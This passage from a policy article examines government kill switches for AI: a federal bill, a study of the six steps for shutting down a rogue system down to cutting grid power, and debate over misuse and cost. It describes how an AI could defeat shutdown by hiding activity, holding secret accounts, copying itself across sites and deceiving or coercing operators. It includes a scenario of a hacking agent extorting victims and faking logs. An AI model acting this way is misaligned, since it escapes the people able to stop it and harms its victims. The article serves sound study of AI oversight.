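The comparison is limited because no institution handles everything an AI agent does, as exchanges handle all of a trading firm's orders. Exchanges keep their own records and must be able to cancel a member's orders themselves, so someone other than the firm can stop the trading and see that it has stopped. The nearest equivalents for an AI agent are the services it uses, such as banks, cloud providers and code hosts, and no rule in the table makes them coordinate a stop.

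### Cutting the power

If nobody can stop an AI system through its software, a government might try to cut off its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study published in October, concludes that US authorities couldn't do this both quickly and legally. The study places cutting power last in a sequence of six responses because it is the most costly and least precise.

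| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it or revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines that the developer doesn't control |
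| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, data-centre landlords | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the grid connection | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

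Backup power is the most obvious obstacle to the last step. Data centres install it to survive a loss of grid power, and Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which it kept facilities running after the grid connection failed. An order to the utility would not be enough. Someone would also have to get the operator to turn off its generators, or enter the site and do it. An operator willing to cooperate could already have shut down the facility at step 4.

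The authorities would also have to find the building where the agent is running. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so an agent could run at many more sites than the few that could train it. If it can copy itself to new machines faster than officials can find it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

Colgan and colleagues think that a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. In that case, officials would need lawful authority, and realistically they would have to get it through the courts, which takes time. In a catastrophe that threatened the whole country, they might ignore the legal obstacles.

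They illustrate this with a mid-sized company that licenses a leading model, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself, demands payments disguised as consulting fees and feeds the company false logs. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on.

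The AI Kill Switch Act would do little here. A mid-sized company is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from the agent, so it would fall below the threshold. The bill would probably cover the developer, but the developer couldn't carry out the order, and the bill gives the Secretary no authority over the data centre's owner or the utility. More generally, Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

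The six steps are also less independent than they look. A developer might refuse to act, be unable to act, have its own systems turned against it, or fail to agree in time that a line has been crossed. An adversarial system could cause any of these failures by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, so officials can't assume that several steps will fail together only by chance.

### Should governments have this power?

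The argument for letting the state order a shutdown starts with the harm to outsiders. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and other outsiders would have none either. A company bears the full loss from shutting down its own product but only part of the damage from leaving it on. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, argues that models get better at escaping control as their other abilities improve, and notes that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony.

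Parag Amin, a lawyer quoted by Newsweek, compares a mandatory kill switch to the fire extinguishers that businesses have to keep. The comparison helps the bill's critics, because US workplace safety rules generally require employers to inspect their extinguishers every month and service them every year, while the AI Kill Switch Act does not specify any inspection of the switch between emergencies.

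Opponents object partly to how vague the proposals are. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) call it "dangerously unclear" who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The federal bill does name an official and list the grounds for a shutdown, but those grounds are so broad that much would depend on the official's judgment.

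The bill's shutdown power could be misused, because the same Secretary would determine that an incident had occurred, issue the order and hear the first appeal. An administration could use these powers, or threaten to use them, against a company that had criticised it. Court review would come later, perhaps after the company's customers had moved to a competitor.

Yet the US government can already shut models down, with fewer rules. In June 2026, it used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view of the episode: the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it or by what standard. A statute requiring stated grounds, a report to Congress and judicial review would constrain officials more than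 current law does, provided it also limited the use of export controls to shut models down.

A time limit would also help. US federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order lapses after 14 days unless the court extends it or the other side agrees to an extension. An emergency AI order could likewise expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it. The government could still act within minutes, and a bad order would end by itself.

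Officials could also make honest mistakes. Suppose that a shutdown would cost the model's users $50 million, and that letting a real incident continue would cause $1 billion in damage, all of which the shutdown would prevent. On these figures alone, an order is worthwhile if the chance that the incident is real exceeds 5%:

*50 million / 1,000 million = 0.05*

If officials could suspend only the accounts involved, at a cost of $5 million, the threshold would fall to 0.5%. A government with only a broad switch therefore needs much better evidence before acting than one with a narrow switch. This is a good reason for the graduated measures that the federal bill mentions, which the Secretary would have to consider but wouldn't have to require.

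The harm a shutdown would do to users can be hard to estimate in advance, because thousands of other products may depend on one model. Officials ordering a shutdown might not know that a hospital's referral system or a utility's control room relied on the model. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and argues that the switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. Supporters can reply that any service on which lives depend needs a fallback anyway, since models also fail without a government order. But many services may not have one yet. A law could require customers in critical sectors to register their dependence on a model and practise working without it.

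Attackers might also seize the switch. An opinion piece in CyberScoop argues that mandatory controls would introduce new weaknesses across digital infrastructure, and compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government plan for encrypted telephones in which federal agencies would have held copies of the keys. In 1994 a researcher found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access, and the plan soon collapsed.

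The comparison is only partly fair. The AI Kill Switch Act lets an official tell a company to act, but the company's own staff operate the switch, and the government gets no key or connection to the company's systems. Large AI providers also already need some way to stop their models, and OpenAI built Control Room without any law requiring it. A mandate might push companies to make one switch powerful enough to stop everything, and forged government orders would be a new way to trigger it. A company could reduce the risk from forged orders by calling the agency back through a channel agreed in advance.

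CyberScoop's article argues for compulsory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules instead of a kill switch. California is already testing liability under existing law. Its attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging inadequate safeguards. All three measures could make an emergency less likely, and legislators could adopt them alongside a kill switch. Red-teaming could supply the test that the federal bill omits, if testers had to attack the shutdown mechanism as well as the model.
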